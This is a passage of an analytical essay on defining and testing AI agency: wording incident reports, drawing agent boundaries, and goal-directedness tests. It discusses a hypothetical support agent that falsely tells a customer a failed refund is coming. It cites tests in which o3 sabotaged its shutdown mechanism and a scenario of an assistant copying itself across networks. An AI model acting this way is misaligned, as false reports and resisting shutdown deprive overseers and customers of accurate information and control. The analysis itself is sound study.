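Stating the level of abstraction still leaves some ontological claims in place. Floridi and Sanders hold that choosing a theory's observables commits it to certain kinds of things, and that their method has the advantage of making this commitment visible. They complain that Dennett's three stances hide their ontological commitments by giving explanation a privileged role without defending the choice of level. This seems only partly fair to *True Believers*, which argues openly that predictive success settles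 whether something has beliefs, but it is a reasonable warning to people who borrow Dennett's vocabulary without his argument.

### What "avoiding ontological claims" can mean

A company that says it makes "no ontological claims" about its agents may be suspending judgement. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* does this when it describes moral agents as "not necessarily exhibiting free will, mental states or responsibility", a description that allows for an artificial agent with all three.

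A writer who calls D's agency a facade, or says that D "merely" simulates having goals, is making a claim about what D is. That claim may well be true, but it needs as much support as the opposite claim. Willison's statement that AI agents cannot form their own intentions is also a claim of this kind, and it goes beyond the definition "tools in a loop".

A third view is that being an agent is nothing more than functioning as one. Dennett holds something like this about belief. On this view, once we know that a system functions as an agent, it makes no sense to ask whether it is *really* one. This is a theory of what agency is, though it can sound modest, and anyone with a substantive account of agency will reject it.

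These writers would answer differently if asked whether D's agency is real. One who suspends judgement would give no answer, one who denies real agency would say no, and one who thinks agency is just the function would say yes, provided that D functions in the right way. Only suspending judgement avoids an ontological claim. A useful check is to ask what an author would have to retract if D turned out to have intentions. An author who was only suspending judgement would have nothing to retract.

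Wording can also beg the question in the other direction. Freire and colleagues warn that even experts slip into intentional language that assumes the understanding or agency under dispute. If a definition requires an agent to "understand its task", anyone who applies it to D has to take a position on whether D understands its task.

### If explanation needs agency, is the agency real?

List argues that if treating a system as an intentional agent explains it well, this is evidence that it is one, especially if no other explanation will do. Similarly, we accept that gravity and electromagnetism are real partly because physical explanations need them. Explaining a sufficiently complex AI system in terms of individual computations may be practically impossible, while an explanation in terms of goals and representations works. That would be evidence of real agency. So if an engineer says that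 talk of D's goals is only a manner of speaking, but admits that nobody could explain D's behaviour without it, then on List's argument the admission undermines the claim.

Unlike Dennett, List treats explanatory success as an indicator of agency, not its definition. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself. List also rejects the objection that a computer is "just" a mechanism. People are made of cells that follow physical laws, but it can still be right to explain their votes by their preferences.

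We can describe a chess computer as choosing the best move, but describing it as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next one explains its behaviour equally well, so List sees no need to treat it as making choices. The same goes for thermostats, and presumably for the script in set-up B. The paper's main subject is free will, which in List's view requires intentional agency, alternatives to choose from and causal control over one's actions. List doesn't try to settle whether any current AI system has it.

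One reply is that a way of talking can be indispensable without describing anything real. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage in which Dennett sketches a view on which there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, but talk of them is "practically indispensable". This view is consistent, but accepting it means giving up human beliefs as well. Anyone who wants to say that humans have beliefs and D does not needs some further difference between them, such as whether they meet the conditions that substantive accounts of agency impose.

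Whether the explanation is indispensable may also depend on who is explaining. Talk of belief may help a homeowner understand a thermostat, while an engineer can do without it. With better tools for studying models, researchers may be able to do without it for D, even though D won't have changed. Dennett's story of the Martians is a partial answer, since the pattern would still be there even if nobody needed it. But the pattern would be in D's behaviour, and it would be a further step to say that matching states inside D produce it. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing might reproduce the pattern by a very different route. This reply seems the strongest one for LLM agents. List's account leaves room for it, because causal control depends on whether a system's high-level states explain its actions better than low-level ones.

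A simpler reply is that the explanation isn't indispensable here. If D's instructions read "resolve every case within an hour", the instruction and the three payment errors may explain the closed ticket well enough. A defender of List could respond that an instruction explains flexible behaviour only if the system somehow adopts it as a goal. Who is right depends on how D behaves when the instruction and the circumstances vary.

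Someone could also accept the argument and grant that D is a real agent in List's sense, but remain neutral about whether it feels anything. List holds that agency doesn't require consciousness, and that moral responsibility requires a further capacity for moral thinking.

List's challenge doesn't require changing a functional definition, just as a definition of "vehicle" can leave out fuel even when everyone knows that a particular car runs on diesel. The challenge does count against people who treat a definition's omission of real agency as evidence that these systems have none, or who insist that nothing we learn from explaining the systems could help settle whether they have it.

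### Rewriting the incident sentence

The manager's sentence about the ticket is easy to improve once it is clear which reading the manager had in mind.

| Reading | Sentence for the incident report | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | "After three payment errors, D closed the ticket and sent the customer a message that the refund was on its way." | The full log of the run and the payment records |
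| Predictive | "When a refund fails, D tends to close the ticket anyway, and we expect it to do so again." | Repeated runs with varied failures, and a comparison with simpler explanations such as a rule in the harness |
| Causal | "D closed the ticket because its model represented closure as the outcome to reach." | Experiments that locate such a state, alter it and check whether the behaviour changes across similar cases |
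| Experiential | "D felt a desire to close the ticket." | A well-supported theory of experience, and evidence that D meets its conditions |

The behavioural sentence should normally come first, because the shop can check it the same afternoon. The predictive one is worth adding if someone has to decide whether to leave D running. Few shops will ever be able to write the causal one. D's writing "I really wanted to get this closed" would be weak evidence for the experiential one, since a model trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not it felt anything.

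"D lied to the customer" needs the same treatment. Lying normally involves knowing that something is false and meaning to deceive. The shop can establish that the message was false and that the harness had sent the model the three error reports before the model wrote it. These facts are more useful than the word "lied" because they rule out that D had no information about the failure.

Verbs such as "requested", "retried" and "closed" rarely cause trouble. "Wanted", "knew" and "decided" are acceptable if the author explains them once, for instance by defining a "goal" as an outcome that D kept pursuing in tests. An author who wants to suspend judgement should also avoid "merely" and "only a machine".

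### How wording affects trust and blame

Experiments so far give less support than one might expect to the common criticism that human-like wording makes people trust AI too much or blame the machine instead of its makers.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people short descriptions of fictitious AI products in eight pairs, such as two self-driving vehicles or two legal advisers. Only one description in each pair, chosen at random, used human-like wording. Participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust, or the one they thought would give its users better output. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description.

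Some results differed by product and type of wording. In the first of the two main studies, participants favored descriptions of products that "know" or "decide" things in 363 of 642 choices about personal trust (about 57%). For self-driving vehicles, they favored wording that suggested independent action in 162 of 314 choices, close to an even split. The first result covers only recommendation systems and personal assistants, so the products as well as the verbs may have affected it.

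*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later reading experiment that covered blame, among other subjects. It analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, who answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups of 162 to 191 people read about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or neutral wording. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

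To measure blame, the researchers described harms involving AI and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Other questions covered loss of control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The Bayes factors, which can show positive support for there being no effect, favoured the conclusion that the wording had little or no immediate effect on these views.

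The method could detect changes of opinion. A fifth group of 97 people read articles that warned explicitly of catastrophic risks from AI, and their views shifted substantially. They also described AI in more human-like terms when they wrote about it afterwards. The articles' arguments evidently mattered more than whether they used verbs normally applied to people.

Neither experiment tested engineers reading incident reports, and both measured only short-term reactions. Hou and colleagues don't rule out an effect from years of such language. But a single "wanted" in the shop's report probably won't make readers blame D instead of the shop. The better reason to correct the word is that the claim may be false, or may stop an investigation before anyone has looked at the harness.

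Giving a system human-like features may matter more than describing it in human terms. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, cites an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had human-like features, and a robot study by Natarajan and Gombolay which found that human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. If this carries over to customer service, the shop should worry more about the name, tone and apologies in D's messages than about the verbs in its internal reports.

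### When the wording is too flat

Writers can also overcorrect by leaving out what the system did. "A status change occurred following payment errors" attributes no desires to anyone, but a reader might conclude that the database had a fault. The sentence omits that D's model requested the closure when it could have tried again or told the customer about the problem. If D tends to do this whenever a refund fails, the report also hides that pattern, and knowing about it would help prevent the next case.

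Lower-level detail doesn't fix this. List, drawing on work about explanation in AI, notes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The shop wants to know why D closed the ticket instead of reporting the failure. A complete record of the model's calculations would contain the cause somewhere, but not in a form that anyone could use to answer that question.

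Freire and colleagues recommend describing a system's specific capacities. They offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some operational autonomy, while people still set its objectives and limits. The term conveys goal pursuit without implying human-like intentions. It is a little awkward for engineers, who already use "tool" for the functions that a model calls, but its definition fits D well.

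Flat wording can also leave out the people responsible. When Hou and colleagues prepared their neutral texts, they replaced a sentence saying that recommendation systems themselves influence what people buy with one saying that companies use the systems to do so. The revision makes the software sound less human and makes it clearer who is responsible. The shop could do the same by writing, "The payment tool failed three times. D closed the ticket and sent the customer a false message, as it had in most of our tests with failed payments. We had not given it a way to pass such cases to staff."

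## Deciding where the agent begins and ends

In an incident report, the "D" in "D closed the ticket" could mean the model, the model with its harness, or everything the shop runs to answer complaints. This ambiguity is harder to ignore in set-up C, where an employee approves each refund. Whether C "issues refunds" depends on whether that employee counts as part of C.

Product names are just as ambiguous. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, points out that academics use "ChatGPT" for the character users meet on the website, for the model together with its settings and web interface, and for the model alone. A claim that is true of one of these may be false of the others.

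### Six boundaries for set-up C

We can keep Willison's "tools in a loop" definition and change only the boundary.

The narrowest candidate for the agent is the model's weights. Milička compares an LLM with a thermostat, which has a sensor, a switch and a very simple model of the world (if the switch is on, the room gets warmer). The LLM has only the model of the world, so by itself it lacks even a thermostat's agency. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report further reasons from the philosopher David Chalmers for not treating the model as the individual: it is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it.

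The hardware is no better a guide to where the agent begins and ends, because successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres, and one chip can process several conversations at once.

A second candidate is therefore a single running conversation. Philosophers call this a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on that conversation, on whatever hardware. If the provider switches models halfway through, Chalmers would still count the conversation as one individual, a "thread". The abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* describes Chalmers's candidates as "quasi-agents" tied to such threads. On this view, the shop has a new agent for every complaint rather than a single agent called C.

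The character that the model presents is a third candidate. Suppose C signs its messages "Robin". Keeling and Street argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that a character like Robin emerges as the user and the model each predict what the other will do. On their view, the character isn't inside the model, so it could survive a change of model. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who considers the lasting character an illusion because separate processing events, often in different places, produce each reply.

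Keeling and Street compare chatbots with a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Attributing desires to the Ruthless Queen, a character in the game, helps to predict what happens, but the game can be explained more simply in terms of the two human players, so the Queen has no mind of her own. They think a chatbot's character has no such simpler explanation. They argue only that such minds are plausible, and they assume that predictive success is enough for having a mind. Even if they are right, the character Robin is a poor boundary for an audit, because the customer helps to sustain the character, while the order look-ups and the approval step happen out of the customer's sight.

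Engineers usually draw the boundary around the model, harness and tools, but a wider boundary would also include the employee. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier argues that a chatbot produces meaningful text only together with a user who writes the prompts and corrects the results. Following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, van Lier treats the pair as one "collaborative agent" in which the human supervises the machine. This description fits C fairly well, since the employee can refuse a refund, but it doesn't fit D, which nobody supervises.

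Finally, the shop might divide C's work among several models, with one reading complaints, another checking orders and a third requesting refunds.

| Boundary | Does it run tools in a loop? | Can it complete a refund without anyone outside the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No |
| One running conversation | Only if requesting a tool counts as running it | No |
| The character, "Robin" | Unclear, since the tools are not part of the conversation | No |
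| Model, harness and tools | Yes | No |
| The same, plus the employee | Yes, with a person at one step | Yes |
| Team of models, with its harness and tools | Yes, although one member may make only a single call | No, if an employee still approves refunds |

A company could therefore advertise that C "handles refunds from start to finish" and tell its auditors that C "never pays out on its own". Both statements can be true, because C includes the employee in the first but not in the second. Including the employee also makes "C has intentions" trivially true, since the employee has intentions.

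### The four choices in a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the boundary is only one of several choices behind any judgment about agency. Under their definition, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), a system has agency if it is an individual, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. An observer must make a choice before judging each property, and the four choices together form a reference frame.

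**Individuality** depends on the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings depending on the activity. Similarly, we could draw the line around a thermostat's wall unit alone or include the heater. (Some accounts require an individual to maintain its own boundary, as living things do.)

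Whether a system is the **source of its own action** depends on the variables, or features of the situation, that the observer includes in a causal model. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not. Kenton and colleagues (2023) developed a method for finding agents in causal models and noted that the result depends on the variables chosen. If the variables are the room's temperature, the thermostat and the heater, the thermostat looks like the source of the switching. If the model also includes the person who set the dial, the thermostat may look like a link in a longer chain.

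**Having a goal** depends on a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C", and a rock fits "has the goal of rolling downhill". The same difficulty appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a system's reward from its behaviour. If the reward $R$ is zero everywhere, every policy $\pi$ has the same expected total:

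$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \cdot 0\Big] = 0$$

A reward of zero makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out answers like this, researchers have to add a criterion, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's question of whether it is useful to describe the system in terms of goals.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools, so its output changes in response to input. But it follows the same rule all winter, so an observer who counts only changes of rule would say that it never adapts.

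A system needs all four properties to have agency, so changing one choice can alter whether it counts as an agent. Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument. They say a precise definition of reference frames and a formal proof are still to come, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

The argument is convincing about boundaries, but this is also its least surprising part, since moving the boundary changes the object being judged, and the judgement can easily change too. Deciding what counts as a meaningful goal, however, means deciding much of what "agent" means, so some of the frame-dependence is the familiar disagreement over definitions.

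### Does a stated frame leave the verdict arbitrary?

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems turn inputs into outputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but fixed rules. Class III systems change their own rules through their activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't enough.

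This probably doesn't avoid frames. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for control that switches fully on or off. The difference may depend on whether the observer counts the device's memory of its last switch. They also acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy. C's class would depend on that boundary too, because its weights stay fixed but its harness could store notes that change how it handles later complaints.

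Their objection also seems too strong. A passenger walking forward on a train moving at 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are facts, and someone who measures badly can get either wrong. Likewise, an observer chooses whether to draw the boundary around the model, harness and tools, but once it is drawn there, it is a fact that C can look up an order without help and can't complete a refund.

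However, physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues offer nothing similar for agency. The choice of frame is also more open to self-interest for agency than for speed, since a company may well profit from a boundary that makes its product look closely supervised. Stating the frame lets others check the verdict, but it doesn't show that the frame was sensible.

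The purpose of the review should decide the frame, as it should decide the definition. An assessor who chooses the frame before seeing any results can then try one or two reasonable alternatives. The choice hardly matters unless the verdict changes, in which case the assessor should report both results. For C, "runs tools in a loop" holds whether or not the frame includes the employee, but "completes refunds by itself" depends on which frame the assessor uses.

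### Whether it is the same agent next month

A boundary also has to extend over time. If the shop reviews C in March and relies on the review in June, it needs to know what counts as the same system. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language model agents differ from "normal" agents on this point. They set four conditions for any agent: observers must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings, it must keep its identity during a session, it must keep that identity from one session to the next, and its actions and descriptions must not contradict each other.

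In their view, several features of LLMs undermine these conditions:

- LLMs are stateless, so continuity depends on what the harness sends back. If C's harness shortened the record and dropped the message that only one kettle was broken, the model might request a refund for two.
- They are stochastic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. C might refund a kettle on Monday and ask for a photograph on Tuesday, in response to identical complaints.
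- They are sensitive to phrasing. A small change in the customer's wording, or in the shop's instructions, can lead to quite different behaviour.
- Everything reaches them as tokens. C's model receives a description of the kettle, which may be ambiguous or written to mislead it.

Perrier and Bennett accept that memory, tools and planning modules help. But they regard stored memory as just more context for an unchanged model, and they note that two agents can share a model and part of their memory, which makes them hard to tell apart. They also suspect that making such a system more stable makes it less versatile.

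They consider the objection that people and companies vary too. They answer that a person persists however others describe them, and a company persists through stable legal practices. They also consider the objection that only function matters, and reply that how much harm the instability does is largely an empirical question and that it may do little in some uses. This concession weakens their broader claim, because the shop can send C the same hundred complaints several times and count how often the outcomes differ. Statelessness is also a property of the model, not of C as a whole, so this criticism depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary.

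Beckmann and Butlin give a different reply, based on what the model stores while it is running. Birch holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little for a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the model also stores numerical results for every token it processes and uses them for later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin see these "attention streams" as a reason to count the running conversation as an individual. However, a computer can delete the stored results and recompute them from the transcript and the same weights, so it isn't obvious that they add much to the continuity Birch already allows.

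The shutdown tests cited in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) are weak evidence for any particular boundary around a model. In these tests, run by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction was to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often after a prompt told them that this was the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but sensitivity to phrasing could explain the same results.

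Arbel and colleagues also raise the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship as its planks are replaced one by one. An agent may likewise receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new memory, and it isn't clear when it has become a different agent. The shop can decide, without solving this puzzle, that a review of C expires when anyone changes the model, the instructions, the tools, the memory or the approval step.

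### Why a team needs its own verdict

Agents are harder to count when models work together. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, with help from other companies' models. Somewhere in the process, an AI authorises a route through a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues suggest counting agents by their goals, so a group that behaves as if it has one coherent set of goals counts as one agent.

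Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty misbehaves and doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one twin deters neither, and the law should treat them as a unit. It is hard to tell which case applies to copies of a model, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

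Even a team with a shared goal may not behave as one of its members would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a project manager gave each of eight coders one part of the work, and the coders could not message each other.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so this was impossible. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, and even with no unnecessary treatment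 the average would be

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445 \text{ dollars.}$$

Every run therefore had to sacrifice some safety or some savings. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

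The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed harm, and whether any tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, and that result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the percentages can't establish that the behaviours caused the gap.

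Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. This brought teams on the sepsis task back into the range of single agents. On the news task, it brought teams within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points behind.

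The study covers only Claude models, and "less safe" here means that teams gave more priority to cost or readership when they had to make trade-offs. But it is strong evidence against assuming that a test result for one agent holds for a team. The model weights were identical in both arrangements, so an assessor who defined the agent as the weights alone could not have described the difference. If the shop divides C among three models, it should test the three together, because the model that requests refunds might assume that another has checked which kettle was broken.

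### A template for stating the boundary

The entries below are for the finance manager, who wants to know whether C can spend money unchecked.

| Item | Entry for set-up C |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether refunds need further controls |
| Inside the boundary | The model, its instructions, the harness, the order look-up and the refund tool |
| Outside the boundary | The customer, and the employee who approves refunds |
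| What counts as its action | A tool request or message that the model produces and the harness carries out |
| What counts as a goal | An outcome that C still works towards when tests block the usual route |
| What counts as adapting | Choosing a different next step after a new message or tool result |
| How many agents | One per complaint for tracing errors; one system for this review |
| When the verdict expires | At any change to the model, instructions, tools, memory or approval step |
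| Verdict | C runs tools in a loop but cannot complete a refund by itself |
| What another boundary would change | With the employee inside, C completes refunds |

If the shop has room for only one sentence, it could write, "C, meaning the model, its harness and its tools but not the staff who approve refunds, chooses its own steps and cannot pay a customer without approval."

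## Testing whether a system pursues a goal

Under the template for set-up C, a goal is any outcome that C still works towards when tests block the usual route. Ordinary logs can't show this, because on a normal day a system that pursues fair refunds and a script that always looks up the order, pays and closes the ticket may leave identical records. Goal-directedness is how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, including what the system would do if circumstances changed. Some methods for detecting it use only a record of behaviour, and others require an experiment.

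### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and compares two ways of predicting the outputs. A device description links inputs directly to outputs, for example "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Under an agent description, the system has a goal and mostly takes the best available action towards it.

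The two descriptions of a thermostat are about equally simple, so it is a borderline case. AlphaGo's policy network plays go well even without searching ahead. A device description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short. A system can therefore be purely reactive inside and still count as an agent on this test.

The observer doesn't have to guess the right rule or the right goal beforehand. $M_d$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the device descriptions under consideration, and $M_g$ is the same kind of average over goals. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" equal odds at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

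$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

One such test uses a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where the system can move in four directions. A device's move depends only on what it is facing (six possibilities) and its last move (four). An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes.

The method classified a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, and did the same for one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified a system that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, because the system's moves were about 940 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was also classified as an agent. Another system set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent only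 when the model of agents allowed for a change of goal. The method classified a hundred random moves as a device, with a probability of 0.92. Random moves follow neither a goal nor a rule, but the method can only choose between agent and device.

### Ten moves towards the red balloon

A small example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a system makes ten moves, each the single best move towards the red balloon. The four balloons are equally likely goals, so red has a weight of 1/4. The observer doesn't know how often an agent makes mistakes and averages over every error rate $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1:

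$$M_g \;\geq\; \frac{1}{4}\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{10}\, d\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{11} \;\approx\; 0.0227$$

This is a minimum because it counts red alone, and the other balloons could only add to it.

Now suppose all ten moves repeat one action in one context, as when the system walks right along an empty corridor. The device model starts with no idea which action this context triggers, so it gives the first move a probability of 1/4. After seeing that move it gives the second 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. Multiplying these gives

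$$M_d = \frac{6}{1716} \approx 0.0035, \qquad P(\text{agent}) \geq \frac{0.0227}{0.0227 + 0.0035} \approx 0.87$$

If the ten moves are instead spread over five contexts, with two identical moves in each, the device model has to start again every time. Each context contributes 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10, so

$$M_d = \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^5 = 0.00001, \qquad P(\text{agent}) > 0.999$$

The number of moves is the same, but the evidence for an agent is now about 2,300 to 1, up from about 6.5 to 1, because a single goal accounts for all ten moves while a device needs a separate rule for each context. Even a hundred identical moves in one context, all of them optimal, would give only about 440 to 1. By the same reasoning, the shop would learn more from a few complaints that each call for a different response than from a long run of refunds for the same broken kettle.

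A probability of 0.87 seems high for a system that has only walked in a straight line. The figure depends on the equal starting odds and the short list of goals. With a hundred possible goals instead of four, the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 0.21. Anyone who reports such a figure should therefore report the list of goals too.

### Changing what the system's actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does. The method might classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because no other rock would reduce the flow of water better, even though the rock isn't trying to do anything. They add that the method struggles when a system has very few possible behaviours, because no goal can shorten a description that is already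 short.

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand one otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

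$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Choosing left gives 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if the ice gets so bad that $p = 0.25$. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should go right again. A mouse that follows this pattern, rather than always turning right, is responding to the consequences of its choice. The mouse must be able to learn about the changes, for instance by playing many rounds.

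Kenton and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. The first produces a diagram of what influences what. The experimenter varies one thing at a time, holds everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from it to whatever changes. These variations include changes to general rules, such as how slippery the ice is, as well as to single events.

The algorithm then checks which responses reveal a goal. If the mouse's choice no longer had any effects, a mouse that cares about results would stop adapting to where the cheese is. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice too. The ice therefore matters to the mouse only as a means to an end, while its interest in the cheese doesn't depend on anything further. The second algorithm uses the finished diagram to label the choice of direction as a decision and getting the cheese as the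 goal.

A thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same two conclusions about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy is frozen after training.

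D's weights are also frozen, but its model receives the result of every tool call, so D may change course within a single run. If it does so in the right way, it seems to satisfy the definition without help from its creators.

The definition is easier to use than the full procedure. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms give the right answer if, among other things, agents always respond optimally and the experimenter can change every relevant rule in a way the agent can respond to. Nobody could meet these conditions for a customer-service system. The algorithms also mistakenly label a person and a robot as one agent when they share the same goal, which matters for teams.

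Outcome devaluation, an experiment from psychology, changes the value of an outcome instead of the way to reach it. Experimenters train a subject to perform an action that earns the outcome, then make the outcome worthless. The subject stops if the action was goal-directed but continues if it was a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for language-model agents, in which the experimenter either sets the reward to zero without telling the agent or tells it that the outcome is now worthless. According to the paper, such simple tasks can have many solutions, so behaviour alone is weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

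### The three conditions of functional agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition. They say that a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- **Action generation:** it uses information from its environment to produce actions in the direction of some objective.
- **Outcome model:** it can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
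- **Adaptation:** when that relationship changes, it can change its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

Each condition comes in degrees. Miehling and colleagues illustrate this with five kinds of system.

| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Autonomous car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
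| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| LLM | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

A reactive system responds only to what it senses now, a stateful one also keeps track of its situation, and an epistemic one acts on flexible knowledge and beliefs. The levels for outcome models come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association means knowing which things tend to occur together, intervention means knowing what an action would cause, and counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened otherwise. A system can adapt by using the context differently, changing its internal parameters, or thinking about how to learn.

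The thermostat meets only one of the three conditions, so it has no functional agency, although Franklin and Graesser would still call it an agent. Functional agency concerns how a system chooses its means and doesn't require goal autonomy, so someone else can set the objective.

### Does the LLM row still fit?

Two of the LLM's three ratings still look right. A model uses the transcript to keep track of a conversation and to adapt, while its weights stay fixed. The third rating, "association", is more doubtful for models trained to act. Miehling and colleagues use the term to mean that an LLM has learned correlations between prompts and responses, and much of the research they cite on its weak causal reasoning dates from 2023. A model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks has also taken millions of actions and learned from the results, and that experience could teach it what its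 actions cause.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can do well across a wide enough variety of simple goals only if it has learned a model that accurately predicts how its environment behaves. An observer could recover this model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

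But these theorems would apply to D only if D performed well across a wide range of goals in its environment, and someone would have to test that. Some recent evidence is discouraging. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a benchmark published in October, puts LLM agents in environments with hidden rules that change over time. The agents have to decide when to explore and notice when what they learned no longer holds. Current agents struggled with both, even though the environments were much simpler than real ones.

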